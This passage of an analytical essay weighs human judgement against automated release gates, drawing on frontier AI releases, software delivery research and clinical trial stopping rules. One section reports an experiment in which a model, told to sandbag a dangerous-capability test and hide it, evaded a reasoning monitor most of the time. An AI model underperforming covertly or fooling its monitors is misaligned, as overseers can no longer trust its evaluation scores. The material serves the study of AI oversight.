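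Other commentators also judged the decision separately from the process behind it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thought the release was correct but that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for the next major model. In a companion post, he quoted the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also didn't expect the model to be dangerous but saw clear potential for groupthink and professional pressure in a survey of Anthropic's own employees.

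A strict gate would not have cleared Opus 4.6, because the model had reached the scores below which Anthropic considered the decision easy. Blocking the release would probably have been a mistake, and human judgement gave the better result here. But that judgement relied on a survey that might well have produced the same answer for a more dangerous model, so this one good result is little reason to trust the method next time.

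### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

With Astra, OpenAI's people and tests pointed towards the same conclusion. After expert assessments and only a few days of tests, OpenAI warned in early August that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity, and it paused its less secure work on the model.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It did so even at the lowest level of reasoning that OpenAI tried. The company suspected that the score was inflated because Astra had learned about some old flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

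OpenAI therefore built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws, a result that contamination could not explain.

Experts then gave Astra real software to attack in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, the model broke into a web browser. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its usual protections, so they asked Astra to try again on the official release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. A program that only recorded whether the attack worked would have counted the first attempt as a success. Astra also defeated the protections of an operating system within 12 hours.

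An outside security company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One route to the Critical level requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's experts had seen Astra succeed against two hardened targets. Someone still had to judge whether all the evidence together amounted to "many". OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold and announced this on 1 September.

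The Safety Advisory Group then advised that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch, and OpenAI's leadership agreed. The company released Astra on 3 September. Some of these steps needed human judgement much more than others.

| Step | What a score could have decided | What people had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing insecure work | Whether an early result was high enough to trigger a pause | Which work met the new security rules |
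| Checking ExploitBench | Nothing, since Astra already had the top score | Whether the model had relied on remembered flaws |
| Declaring Astra Critical | Whether it did better than Sol on new flaws | Whether the evidence amounted to "many hardened" systems |
| Allowing internal use | Whether Astra passed a test of staying within its permitted limits | What the test should cover |
| Releasing Astra | Whether it refused enough harmful requests | Whether all the safeguards together were enough |

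OpenAI introduced safety tests that could block internal use, which is something like an automatic gate. For the release, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. A gate could have required 90%, but someone would have had to choose that figure. OpenAI also relied on monitoring and account restrictions to stop attacks that the model didn't refuse.

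Using ExploitBench alone as the gate would have led to the same conclusion about Astra's ability, perhaps sooner and partly for the wrong reason. An inflated score on a capability threshold leads to stronger safeguards, so a team eager to launch could have used the suspected contamination as an excuse to dismiss the result. OpenAI ran a new test instead, which is good evidence that it took the danger seriously.

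The biology tests show that how a company scores refusals can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. On one set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, OpenAI used an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. A gate that used the raw score would have counted those refusals as lack of knowledge. With refusals counted as correct, Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of four tests, and OpenAI treated it as having a High level of ability as a precaution.

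OpenAI used four tests, three of them new, to assess whether Astra reached the Critical level in biology. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. OpenAI based the thresholds for the new tests partly on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It called these thresholds preliminary and said they were difficult to set.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks as a precaution. According to a White House official quoted there, the company had voluntarily informed the administration. It did not restart a large training run until 28 August. At launch, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cybersecurity features. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards would sometimes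 interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI accepted these minor false blocks to reduce the chance of a far more serious false pass.

OpenAI also released Astra with a weakness that affects future gates. The company monitors its models partly by reading their written reasoning, and it found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there. In one experiment, researchers told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. Researchers had asked for this behaviour, so the result doesn't mean that Astra would do it unprompted. But a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring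 only if the model was trying, whether the score is used by a committee or an automated gate.

### Anthropic's delay, November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay that no test result or incident had triggered. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the aim was to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developer intends). The company put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, but continued smaller research. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

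Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei's new essay followed one in September in which he had called for slower AI development. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also covered the delay. It is too early to know whether the extra time will make the next model safer.

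A release gate couldn't have made this decision, because there was no candidate model to test. A company could write a rule that stops training until its security reaches some standard, but someone would still have to notice that the old standard was too low. In February, Anthropic had dropped its general commitment to pause, so it wasn't carrying out an earlier promise either. The delay is therefore some evidence that a company will slow down at its own discretion, although six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than an indefinite pause.

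Outsiders can easily check whether Anthropic waits until January, but a measure that lasts "until the filters improve" depends on the company's own judgement of when they are good enough. Anthropic is also trying out a fixed 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. That rule doesn't require a judgement about whether a particular model is dangerous, and neither does OpenAI's decision to monitor all sufficiently capable models.

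### Whether advisers are free to object

In all these cases, the final decision-makers depended on what staff were able and willing to tell them. In the GPT-4o case, the staff who had doubts raised them, and OpenAI launched anyway. It would be more worrying if staff stopped raising doubts, because there would then be no disagreement for anyone to report.

The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July concerns this kind of advice. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) gives both sides, which agree on more than the headlines suggest. Senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks, such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job. It remains unclear whether anyone below Jain still looks at all the risks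 together.

About a week after the reported change, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical ability in Astra. The new arrangement evidently didn't stop staff from reporting unwelcome findings. But cybersecurity has its own specialists, and a danger that neither of two teams was clearly responsible for would be a harder test of the arrangement.

That autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. All three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR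 was part of the job. The three also feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Others resigned, including David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, judged its current models low-risk but personally put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%.

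These disputes matter because the quality of a sign-off decision depends on the evidence that reaches the people who sign. If researchers believe that an awkward conversation with an outside evaluator could get them fired, a committee may hear fewer objections without knowing it. The disputes don't show that any particular release was a mistake, and outsiders can't check the confidential details behind the dismissals.

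Outside evaluators don't answer to the company's managers, but they rely on the company for access. The UK's AI Security Institute had limited time with Astra and couldn't finish testing how easily monitors could follow the model when it worked as an agent. METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence on Opus 4.6 under a confidentiality agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic let METR publish its criticisms in full, but METR wants future agreements to let a company remove only sensitive details, not block the whole review.

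## What software delivery shows about removing human approval

Frontier AI companies release too few models, and publish too little about each decision, for anyone to tell whether human sign-off prevents bad releases. Ordinary software provides far more evidence. Large internet companies release thousands of changes a day, and researchers have spent more than a decade asking software teams how they approve changes and how often those changes go wrong.

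### Approval by a board or by a colleague

In many large companies, a developer who wants to change a live system needs approval from a senior manager or a *change advisory board*, a committee from outside the team. The change then waits, sometimes for a fortnightly meeting. Other companies rely on *peer review*, in which a colleague on the same team reads the new code and approves it. Automated tests then check the change, and a program puts it into use if they pass.

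People approve the change under both peer review and approval boards. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, recommends peer review in its guide *Streamlining change approval*, partly because it satisfies a common regulatory rule that nobody may approve their own change. The guide also argues that board members may be too far from a change to understand its effects. Most of the research therefore compares distant approvers with close ones, so it is weaker evidence about having no approver.

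### What the surveys found

DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) grew out of surveys by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, and has belonged to Google Cloud since 2018. It judges teams mainly on four measures. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) sorted respondents into four groups by these measures, and the typical answers of the best and worst groups differed widely.

| Measure | Best group | Worst group |
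|---|---|---|
| How often the team releases | Several times a day | Every one to six months |
| Time from finished code to live use | Under a day | One to six months |
| Time to restore service after a failure | Under an hour | One week to one month |
| Changes that degrade the service and need a fix | 0–15% | 46–60% |

*Accelerate* (2018) drew on surveys of more than 2,000 companies, according to Refactoring's *The Four Measures of Software Delivery Performance*. Teams that needed outside approval released less often, took longer to get a change into use and recovered more slowly from failures, but outside approval did not correlate with the change failure rate. The book concluded that such approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all", as quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023). Requiring approval only for high-risk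 changes did not correlate with performance, according to the reading notes *Book thoughts and notes accelerate*.

The 2019 survey examined the question again with almost 1,000 respondents. Those whose organisation required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the worst group, which made up 12% of the sample. If half of all respondents had such a process, about 17% of those with one would be in the worst group, compared with 7% of those without.

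DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures. It did find support for the idea that approvals slow teams down, so they release larger batches less often, and that these batches fail more often. Suppose a team finishes five changes a week, each with a 2% chance of a serious fault. About 10% of its releases will contain a serious fault if it releases every week, compared with about 33% if it waits for a monthly approval board and releases 20 changes together.

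The team produces the same number of faults either way, so part of the higher failure rate comes from counting releases instead of faults. But the larger batch also does real harm, because engineers have to search 20 changes for the cause and a rollback removes the good changes along with the bad one.

Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports similar results from a separate survey. Sending every change to a board was not correlated with availability or the failure rate, but "effective change management" was strongly correlated with better availability. Respondents may have called their process effective because their systems ran well, which would make the second result hard to interpret.

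### What the surveys can't establish

These teams were not randomly assigned an approval process, and DORA notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. A team with frequent outages is therefore more likely to end up with a board, which could make boards look useless even if they prevented some failures. The survey covered only one point in time, so it can't show whether the board or the outages came first.

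Respondents described their approval process and their results, so someone frustrated with an approval board may have described their results more negatively. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth. It acknowledges that the sample is probably limited to people familiar with DevOps, a movement that favours frequent, automated releases. It did check whether industry and company size explained the results, and found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees did worse.

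The measure of failure was crude too. The lowest failure rate respondents could choose was 0% to 15%, and this was the typical answer in three of the four groups. A board that cut a team's failures from 12% to 4% would not have changed that team's answer. The measure also counts a brief slowdown the same as a week-long outage, so it would barely change if a board prevented only the rare disasters.

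A board might catch some faults while the delay it causes creates others. If the two effects roughly cancelled out, the surveys would find no correlation between board approval and failures, as they would if the board had no effect. A company could test this by randomly sending half of its routine changes to the board and half to peer review, keeping batch sizes equal, and comparing the incidents that followed.

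Slow teams can also be stable. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) calls the trade-off between speed and stability "a myth", because the two groups that did well on both made up about 40% of its sample. But another 15% belonged to a group that released more slowly and had very stable systems and little burnout. Some fast teams are reliable, but this doesn't mean that every careful team would become more reliable by speeding up.

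Records of actual changes avoid some of the problems with surveys. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed about a million changes at financial firms and found that boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they considered. Some boards rejected no changes in 2019. sysdesign-wiki reasonably concludes that a board that approves everything isn't filtering out risk, but a high approval rate alone proves little. Maiorano's automatic gate also promoted nearly every build, and developers may prepare more carefully when they know a board will review their changes. Judging a board requires knowing what share of the bad changes it stopped.

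In 2022, a faulty change at the Swedish bank Swedbank caused an outage and left many customers with wrong account balances. None of the bank's controls caught the problem, and the regulator's complaint was that staff hadn't followed the bank's own change process. The case shows that a written procedure doesn't help if people can bypass it. It is weaker evidence than sysdesign-wiki suggests, because we can't tell much from it about whether a proper review would have found the fault.

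There is good evidence from software delivery that outside approval slows routine changes, and fair evidence that it doesn't greatly reduce ordinary failures. There is almost no evidence about rare, very harmful failures, which matter most in a frontier release.

### When AI writes more of the code

Developers who use AI tools produce more changes for people or automated systems to check. In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in the amount of software teams delivered and a 7.2% rise in instability, which covers failed releases and unplanned repairs. DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people found that those who used AI more reported higher output but, as in 2024, more instability. This time, DORA warned that these were comparisons between people, not established effects.

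DORA tested one defence of faster releases and found no evidence that teams using AI can fix faults so quickly that the faults matter less. Instability was associated with worse products and more burnout, and heavier use of AI didn't weaken the association.

*Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, published by Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams, reports that developers with AI assistants merged 98% more code changes while their organisations' delivery measures stayed flat. At Spotify, monthly merged code changes more than doubled, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). In response, Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity.

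If the number of changes doubles and reviewers have no more time, each change gets half as much attention. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) uses the term "verification tax" for the extra checking that AI-generated code needs because it can look correct when it isn't. The report also warns that the volume of code can overwhelm manual review. This affects peer review as well as approval boards.

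A small rise in the failure rate matters more when the number of releases is rising too. DORA gives a hypothetical example in which a company goes from 50 releases a year to 56 and its failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. Failed releases increase by about a third, from 2.5 a year to 3.4. If each causes four hours of downtime at $100,000 an hour, the annual cost rises from $1 million to $1.34 million. DORA recommends smaller batches and stronger version control, so that teams catch more errors before users see them.

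### Continuous deployment at Facebook and OANDA

Surveys depend on what people remember and choose to report, but a few companies have published their own records. In *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (2016), Savor, Douglas and colleagues studied two companies that released small changes continually. Facebook was already very large, while OANDA was a much smaller currency-trading firm, where a faulty release could quickly lose money.

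The researchers measured productivity by the amount of code each developer put into use, and quality by the number of problems in live systems, graded by severity. Facebook's engineering team grew about 20-fold and its code about 50-fold over the period, but neither productivity nor quality fell. The number of critical problems stayed roughly constant while the number of releases rose, so each release became less likely to cause one.

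Several of the researchers worked at these companies, which had both chosen continuous deployment because they thought it would suit them. The study shows that continuous deployment can work at a large scale, but not that a company that dropped its approval board would get the same results. Developers at Facebook also reviewed each other's code before release, so Facebook is another case of close human approval combined with automation.

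Facebook later also stopped requiring people to approve each change. Chuck Rossi, who ran its release engineering, explained in *Rapid Release at Massive Scale* (2017) that developers used to request a place for each change in one of three daily releases, which together carried 500 to 700 changes. Under the new system, changes that passed the automated tests went to Facebook's employees, then to 2% of its servers and finally to all of them. Automatic alerts could block a release at each stage, and staff could still intervene with an emergency stop button.

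### How an automatic gate fails

A gate loses much of its value if its tests often fail when nothing is wrong with the code. A *flaky test* can both pass and fail on the same code, perhaps because it depends on how quickly another program responds. Google's John Micco reported in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (2016) that about 1.5% of test runs gave a flaky result, and that almost 16% of the company's tests were flaky to some degree. Flaky tests were involved in 84% of the cases where a passing test began to fail.

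If a release has to pass 100 tests and each has an independent 1.5% chance of failing at random, at least one will fail 78% of the time. Developers who see this every day learn to blame the test and rerun it, and they are usually right.

Google let developers mark a test as flaky, so that it counted as a failure only after failing three times in a row. A test that fails at random 20% of the time then raises a false alarm in only 0.8% of cases. But the same rule catches a real fault that shows up in half of all runs only 12.5% of the time. Google also removed the flakiest tests from the gate until someone fixed them, which Micco acknowledged could hide real bugs. A gate that retries a language model's failures can also miss real faults that appear only in some runs.

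A faulty gate can also pass a bad release. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent Windows computers a small file meant to help its software recognise new kinds of attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, the file required 21 pieces of information but the software supplied only 20, and the computers crashed when the software tried to read the missing one.

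CrowdStrike's Content Validator, a program meant to catch bad files, passed the file because it was also written for software that supplied 21 pieces of information. Earlier files hadn't exposed the mistake because they accepted any value for the last piece, so the software never had to read it. CrowdStrike said it had relied on the validator and on the success of those earlier updates.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the software itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it sent files like this one to everybody at once. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't download the correction, and someone had to repair them by hand.

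A manager's sign-off would probably not have prevented this, since the manager would have seen a report that the file had passed. Installing the file on a few ordinary Windows computers first would almost certainly have exposed the fault. The outage is therefore a stronger argument for releasing in stages than for human approval. It also shows the danger of skipping the full process for changes that seem minor. An AI company could make the same mistake if it tested new weights carefully but let staff edit the chatbot's standing instructions or safety filter settings without testing the changes.

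### Which model releases meet the same conditions

Automated approval has worked well in software when changes are small, failures show up within minutes, rollback is quick and only a few users are exposed at first. CrowdStrike's update was small and its failure was obvious immediately, but everyone received it at the same time and withdrawing it didn't repair the damage. Model releases vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

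| Condition | Bank's weekly fraud classifier | Chatbot update | New frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change | Usually | Sometimes | No |
| Failure visible within minutes | Crashes, but not missed frauds | Errors, but not flattery or bad advice | Errors, but often not misuse |
| Quick rollback | Yes, if last week's model still works | Hours to a day | Only if the company hosts the model |
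| Limited exposure | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the weights are public |

Even the bank's classifier is harder to review than ordinary software, because nobody can read a change to a model's weights the way a colleague can read a ten-line change to a program and see what it does. The bank can have someone review changes to the training code, but it has to infer how much the classifier itself has changed from how often the new model disagrees with the old one.

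Those disagreements can also help with the slow feedback. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, staff who investigate 200 random payments on the first day will probably find no frauds. They will learn much more from 200 payments on which the two models disagree. If the bank investigates these payments and limits the first day's exposure, it has a good case for letting the gate decide on routine weekly updates.

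A chatbot update is harder to keep small. The flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, combined several training changes. A company could release such changes one at a time, so that the latest would be the most likely cause if behaviour got worse, but this would take more rounds of training and testing. Limiting how many users got the GPT-4o update wouldn't have been enough, because the users who tried it first liked it. An automatic gate is reasonable for faults that a live test can measure, such as failed requests and slow answers. For changes in how the chatbot treats people, somebody needs to read conversations and have the power to stop the release.

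Releasing a frontier model to only a few users may not limit the harm. If a faulty fraud model handles 5% of payments, the bank suffers about 5% of the losses it would suffer from a full release. But with a frontier model, one successful attacker may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose 40 of a model's future users would try to misuse it, and the company first gives access to a random 5% of users. There is about an 87% chance that this group includes at least one of the 40. Choosing the first users for their trustworthiness reduces the risk much more, but somebody has to decide whom to trust.

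DORA recommends that boards stop approving individual code changes so they have time for decisions that require senior people to weigh a faster launch against the risk to the business. It doesn't recommend automating those decisions, even for ordinary software. Launching a frontier model is the same kind of decision, except that much of the risk falls on people outside the company.

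## What clinical trials show about stopping rules and the committees that apply them

Medical researchers also have to make risky decisions on incomplete evidence. If a new heart drug seems to be saving lives halfway through a trial, continuing means withholding it from the patients on placebo. But stopping early could send a useless drug to market because of a lucky run of results. Many trials handle this with a *stopping boundary* and a *data monitoring committee*. The boundary is a threshold, fixed before the trial, for ending it early based on interim results. The committee is an independent group that sees those results and recommends whether to continue, and it can recommend departing from the boundary.

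### Why early looks need a stricter rule

Researchers usually accept that a drug works if there is less than a 5% chance that a useless drug would produce a difference as large as the one they observed. This keeps the false positive rate at 5% if they test once, at the end of the trial. If they also test halfway through and stop as soon as a result is significant, the rate is higher because a useless drug has two chances to pass. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the overall false positive rates for equally spaced tests.

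| Number of looks at the data | Chance that a useless drug appears to work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

Two separate trials would give a false positive rate of 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. Two looks at one trial give a lower rate because the second test includes all the patients from the first, so the two results tend to agree. Looking repeatedly is therefore a milder version of retrying a gate until a candidate model passes. But the rate rises with every look, and *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* notes that a researcher who kept testing indefinitely would eventually get a significant result for any useless treatment.

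Checking results repeatedly and stopping at the first significant one also produces more false positives when a company compares two versions of a product on live traffic. In simulations of such A/B tests, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found false-positive rates above 8% with two looks and above 11% with four. A bank increases its risk of a false positive in the same way if it checks its live comparison every morning and promotes the new fraud model on the first day it looks significantly better.

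### Two ways to divide up the 5%

The two best-known boundaries come from Stuart Pocock and from Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, who published them in the late 1970s. Both use *z*, the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error. A single test at the 5% level requires a *z* of at least 1.96. As *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains, Pocock requires the same value at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming start with a very high value and lower it as data accumulate. At look *k* of *K*, the required values are

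Pocock: *z* ≥ *c*<sub>P</sub>

O'Brien-Fleming: *z* ≥ *c*<sub>OF</sub> × √(*K*/*k*).

Statisticians choose each constant so that a useless drug has a 5% chance of crossing the boundary at one or more of the looks. For five looks, the constants are 2.41 and 2.04. The table also gives the p-value for each boundary, the chance that a useless drug would produce a difference at least that large at that look.

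| Look | Share of data | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 (p = 0.016) | 4.56 (p = 0.000005) |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 (p = 0.016) | 3.23 (p = 0.0013) |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 (p = 0.016) | 2.63 (p = 0.008) |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 (p = 0.016) | 2.28 (p = 0.023) |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 (p = 0.016) | 2.04 (p = 0.041) |

Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop a trial early but requires stronger evidence at the final test. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary makes it almost impossible to stop at the first look, but leaves the final test nearly as easy to pass as an ordinary one. A final *z* of 2.2 would fail under Pocock's rule but pass under O'Brien and Fleming's, as it would in a trial with no interim looks.

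Suppose a trial will give 2,000 patients a heart drug and 2,000 a placebo, with five looks at the data. At the second look there are 800 patients in each group, and 85 have died on the drug and 120 on the placebo. The death rates are 10.6% and 15%, a difference of 4.4 percentage points with a standard error of 1.7, so *z* is 2.62. That is high enough to stop the trial under Pocock's boundary but not under O'Brien and Fleming's.

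If the trial continues and 50 of the next 400 patients in each group die, the totals are 135 and 170 deaths. *z* falls to 2.1, below both boundaries, and the apparent reduction in deaths shrinks from 29% to 21%. If the original difference persists instead, *z* rises to 3.2 and crosses both boundaries at the third look. The stricter rule would then have reached the same answer one look later, after 17 or 18 more deaths among the 400 new placebo patients than among the 400 new patients on the drug.

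Both boundaries require researchers to know in advance how many looks there will be and when. But committees meet on particular dates, and nobody knows beforehand exactly how many patients will have enrolled by then. Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this problem in 1983 with *alpha spending*. Alpha is the permitted false-positive rate, here 5%, and a spending function sets how much of it the trial may use by the time it has collected a given share of its data.

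The simplest function spends alpha, the 5% false-positive allowance, in proportion to the data. If the committee first meets with 30% of the data, it can use 30% of the allowance, so the result must be significant at the 1.5% level. If it next meets at 50%, the total allowance rises to 2.5%. Statisticians then set the second boundary so that a useless drug has a 1% chance of crossing it without having crossed the first. The total can't exceed 5% however many times the committee meets, provided nobody schedules a meeting because the results look promising.

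Other spending functions approximate the older boundaries. Halfway through the trial, a Pocock-like function has spent about 3.1 of the five percentage points, and an O'Brien-Fleming-like function only 0.3. In the A/B simulations, adding one interim look with O'Brien-Fleming boundaries raised the maximum sample only slightly, from 500 to between 502 and 519.

### Who decides

A data monitoring committee's main job is to recommend to the sponsor, usually a drug company, whether to continue, modify or stop a trial, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024). The sponsor then decides. The FDA, the US drug regulator, requires a committee only for certain emergency research on patients who can't give consent (Hall Render, *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, 2024). In other trials, sponsors appoint one because they need somebody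 independent to look at the results.

Some of the FDA's current advice is in draft. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) is meant to replace guidance from 2006 but is still marked as a draft. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), which covers trials that may change course because of interim results, is a draft of an international guideline by the ICH, a body in which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* lists a final guideline on good clinical practice, but not E20, from the ICH's June 2026 meeting.

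The E20 draft strongly recommends that only the committee and a separate group of statisticians see the interim results for each treatment. If doctors learn that a drug is doing badly so far, they may enrol fewer patients, and patients may stop taking it. The trial could then fail because of an early result that was only bad luck. The sponsor normally learns only the committee's recommendation, but it may also see the key results if it has to decide whether to follow a recommendation to stop.

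A decision about a trial can reveal its results. If a formula enlarges the trial when the drug's effect looks small, anyone who knows the formula can work out the effect from the new size. The E20 draft suggests allowing only a few sizes, so that each is compatible with a wide range of results. The Ladder protects a leaderboard in much the same way, by reporting scores only in large steps.

The E20 draft guideline generally favors statistical methods that remain valid if the committee departs from the rule. Suppose a trial plans to continue with whichever of two doses works better. Halfway through, the doses work equally well, but the higher one has an unexpected side effect. A committee that had to follow the rule would ignore the side effect. The draft therefore says sponsors should acknowledge in the plan that the committee may depart from the rule, and outline the factors that could lead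 it to do so. If the statistical method requires the committee to follow the rule strictly, the protocol must say so.

### Which boundaries a committee can safely ignore

Trials can also stop for *futility*, when the drug is unlikely to show a benefit by the end. The E20 draft recommends treating futility rules as nonbinding, because the decision "is usually not an algorithmic process" and may depend on safety or on other signs that the drug works. A committee can override such a rule without raising the false-positive rate, but it must still follow the requirements for declaring a benefit.

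Suppose 1,000 trials test useless drugs, with boundaries for benefit that let 50 of the drugs appear to work. Adding a futility rule ends several hundred of the trials early, including perhaps five in which the drug would otherwise have appeared to work, so the number of false positives falls to 45. If every committee ignored the futility rule, the number would return to 50 but could not go higher, because each drug would still have to cross the same boundary for benefit.

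A sponsor could take advantage of the futility rule by making the boundary for benefit easier to cross, until 50 useless drugs passed again. The futility rule would then be binding, since ignoring it would raise the number to about 55. The E20 draft advises against this design because a committee with a good reason to continue the trial would damage it by doing so.

If a committee recommends approval at the second look because a *z* of 2.2 seems promising, even though it hasn't crossed the boundary, useless drugs get an extra chance to pass. This raises the false-positive rate above what the boundaries were set to allow. An unplanned look has the same effect. Continuing a trial after a result has crossed the boundary for benefit doesn't raise the false-positive rate, but patients on placebo go without a drug that may work.

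Futility rules can do harm even when committees follow them. In the A/B simulations, stopping for futility after an ordinary significance test lowered the false-positive rate below 5%, but it also cut the chance of detecting a real improvement to well below the intended 80%.

The Coronary Drug Project, an American trial that began in the 1960s, shows why a committee might continue a trial after a promising result. It compared several treatments with a placebo in men who had survived a heart attack. On several occasions, deaths were lower on the drug clofibrate than on placebo, and the difference was statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. The committee let the trial continue because it knew that repeated looks at the data would produce such results by chance. After five years, 20.0% of the men on clofibrate had died, compared with 20.9% on placebo.

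That limit was looser than a modern stopping boundary, so the case supports better boundaries as much as it supports committees. SPRINT, a more recent trial that compared blood pressure targets, did have a formal boundary. Its results crossed the boundary at two consecutive interim analyses before the sponsor accepted the committee's recommendation to stop in 2015. Waiting for a second crossing reduces the risk of stopping a trial because of a chance result.

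### Whether trials that stop early exaggerate the benefit

A boundary limits how often a useless drug appears to work, but it doesn't make the estimate of a drug's effect accurate. Suppose a trial has a 90% chance of detecting the effect its designers expect. The trial will cross the O'Brien-Fleming boundary at the second of five looks only if the drug appears at least roughly one and a half times as effective as they expected. Any trial that stops at that look will therefore report a large effect, even if the drug's real effect is ordinary.

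Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010) measured how much trials stopped early for benefit exaggerate treatment effects in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*. They compared 91 such trials with 424 that were not stopped early, across the same 63 medical questions. Specialists judged whether the trials were similar enough to compare without seeing their results.

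The comparison used *relative risk*, the rate of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the rate without it. A relative risk of 0.8 means the treatment prevents 20% of bad outcomes. On average, the relative risk in the trials stopped early was 0.71 times that in the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.77. A 20% reduction in the other trials would typically correspond to a 43% reduction in the stopped ones (1 − 0.8 × 0.71). For 39 of the 63 questions, the pooled results of the trials that hadn't stopped early showed no significant benefit.

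The gap was largest in trials with few deaths, heart attacks or other outcome events.

| Events when the trial stopped | Relative risk compared with other trials | How a 20% reduction would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 0.37 times | 70% |
| 200–500 | 0.65 times | 48% |
| More than 500 | 0.88 times | 30% |

Of the 91 stopped trials, 69 had a stopping rule planned in advance and at least 64 had a data monitoring committee. Having a rule made no clear difference once Bassler and colleagues accounted for the number of events. They concluded that a rule should require a large number of events before a trial can stop.

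Other statisticians had published more reassuring results in 2009. Korn, Freidlin and Mooney reviewed cancer trials that had stopped or reported early, and found that later follow-up seldom changed the results substantially. Freidlin and Korn's simulations also showed little difference when the drug's true effect was large. Bassler and colleagues answered that a committee doesn't know whether the true effect is large, and that the simulations didn't address small or absent effects.

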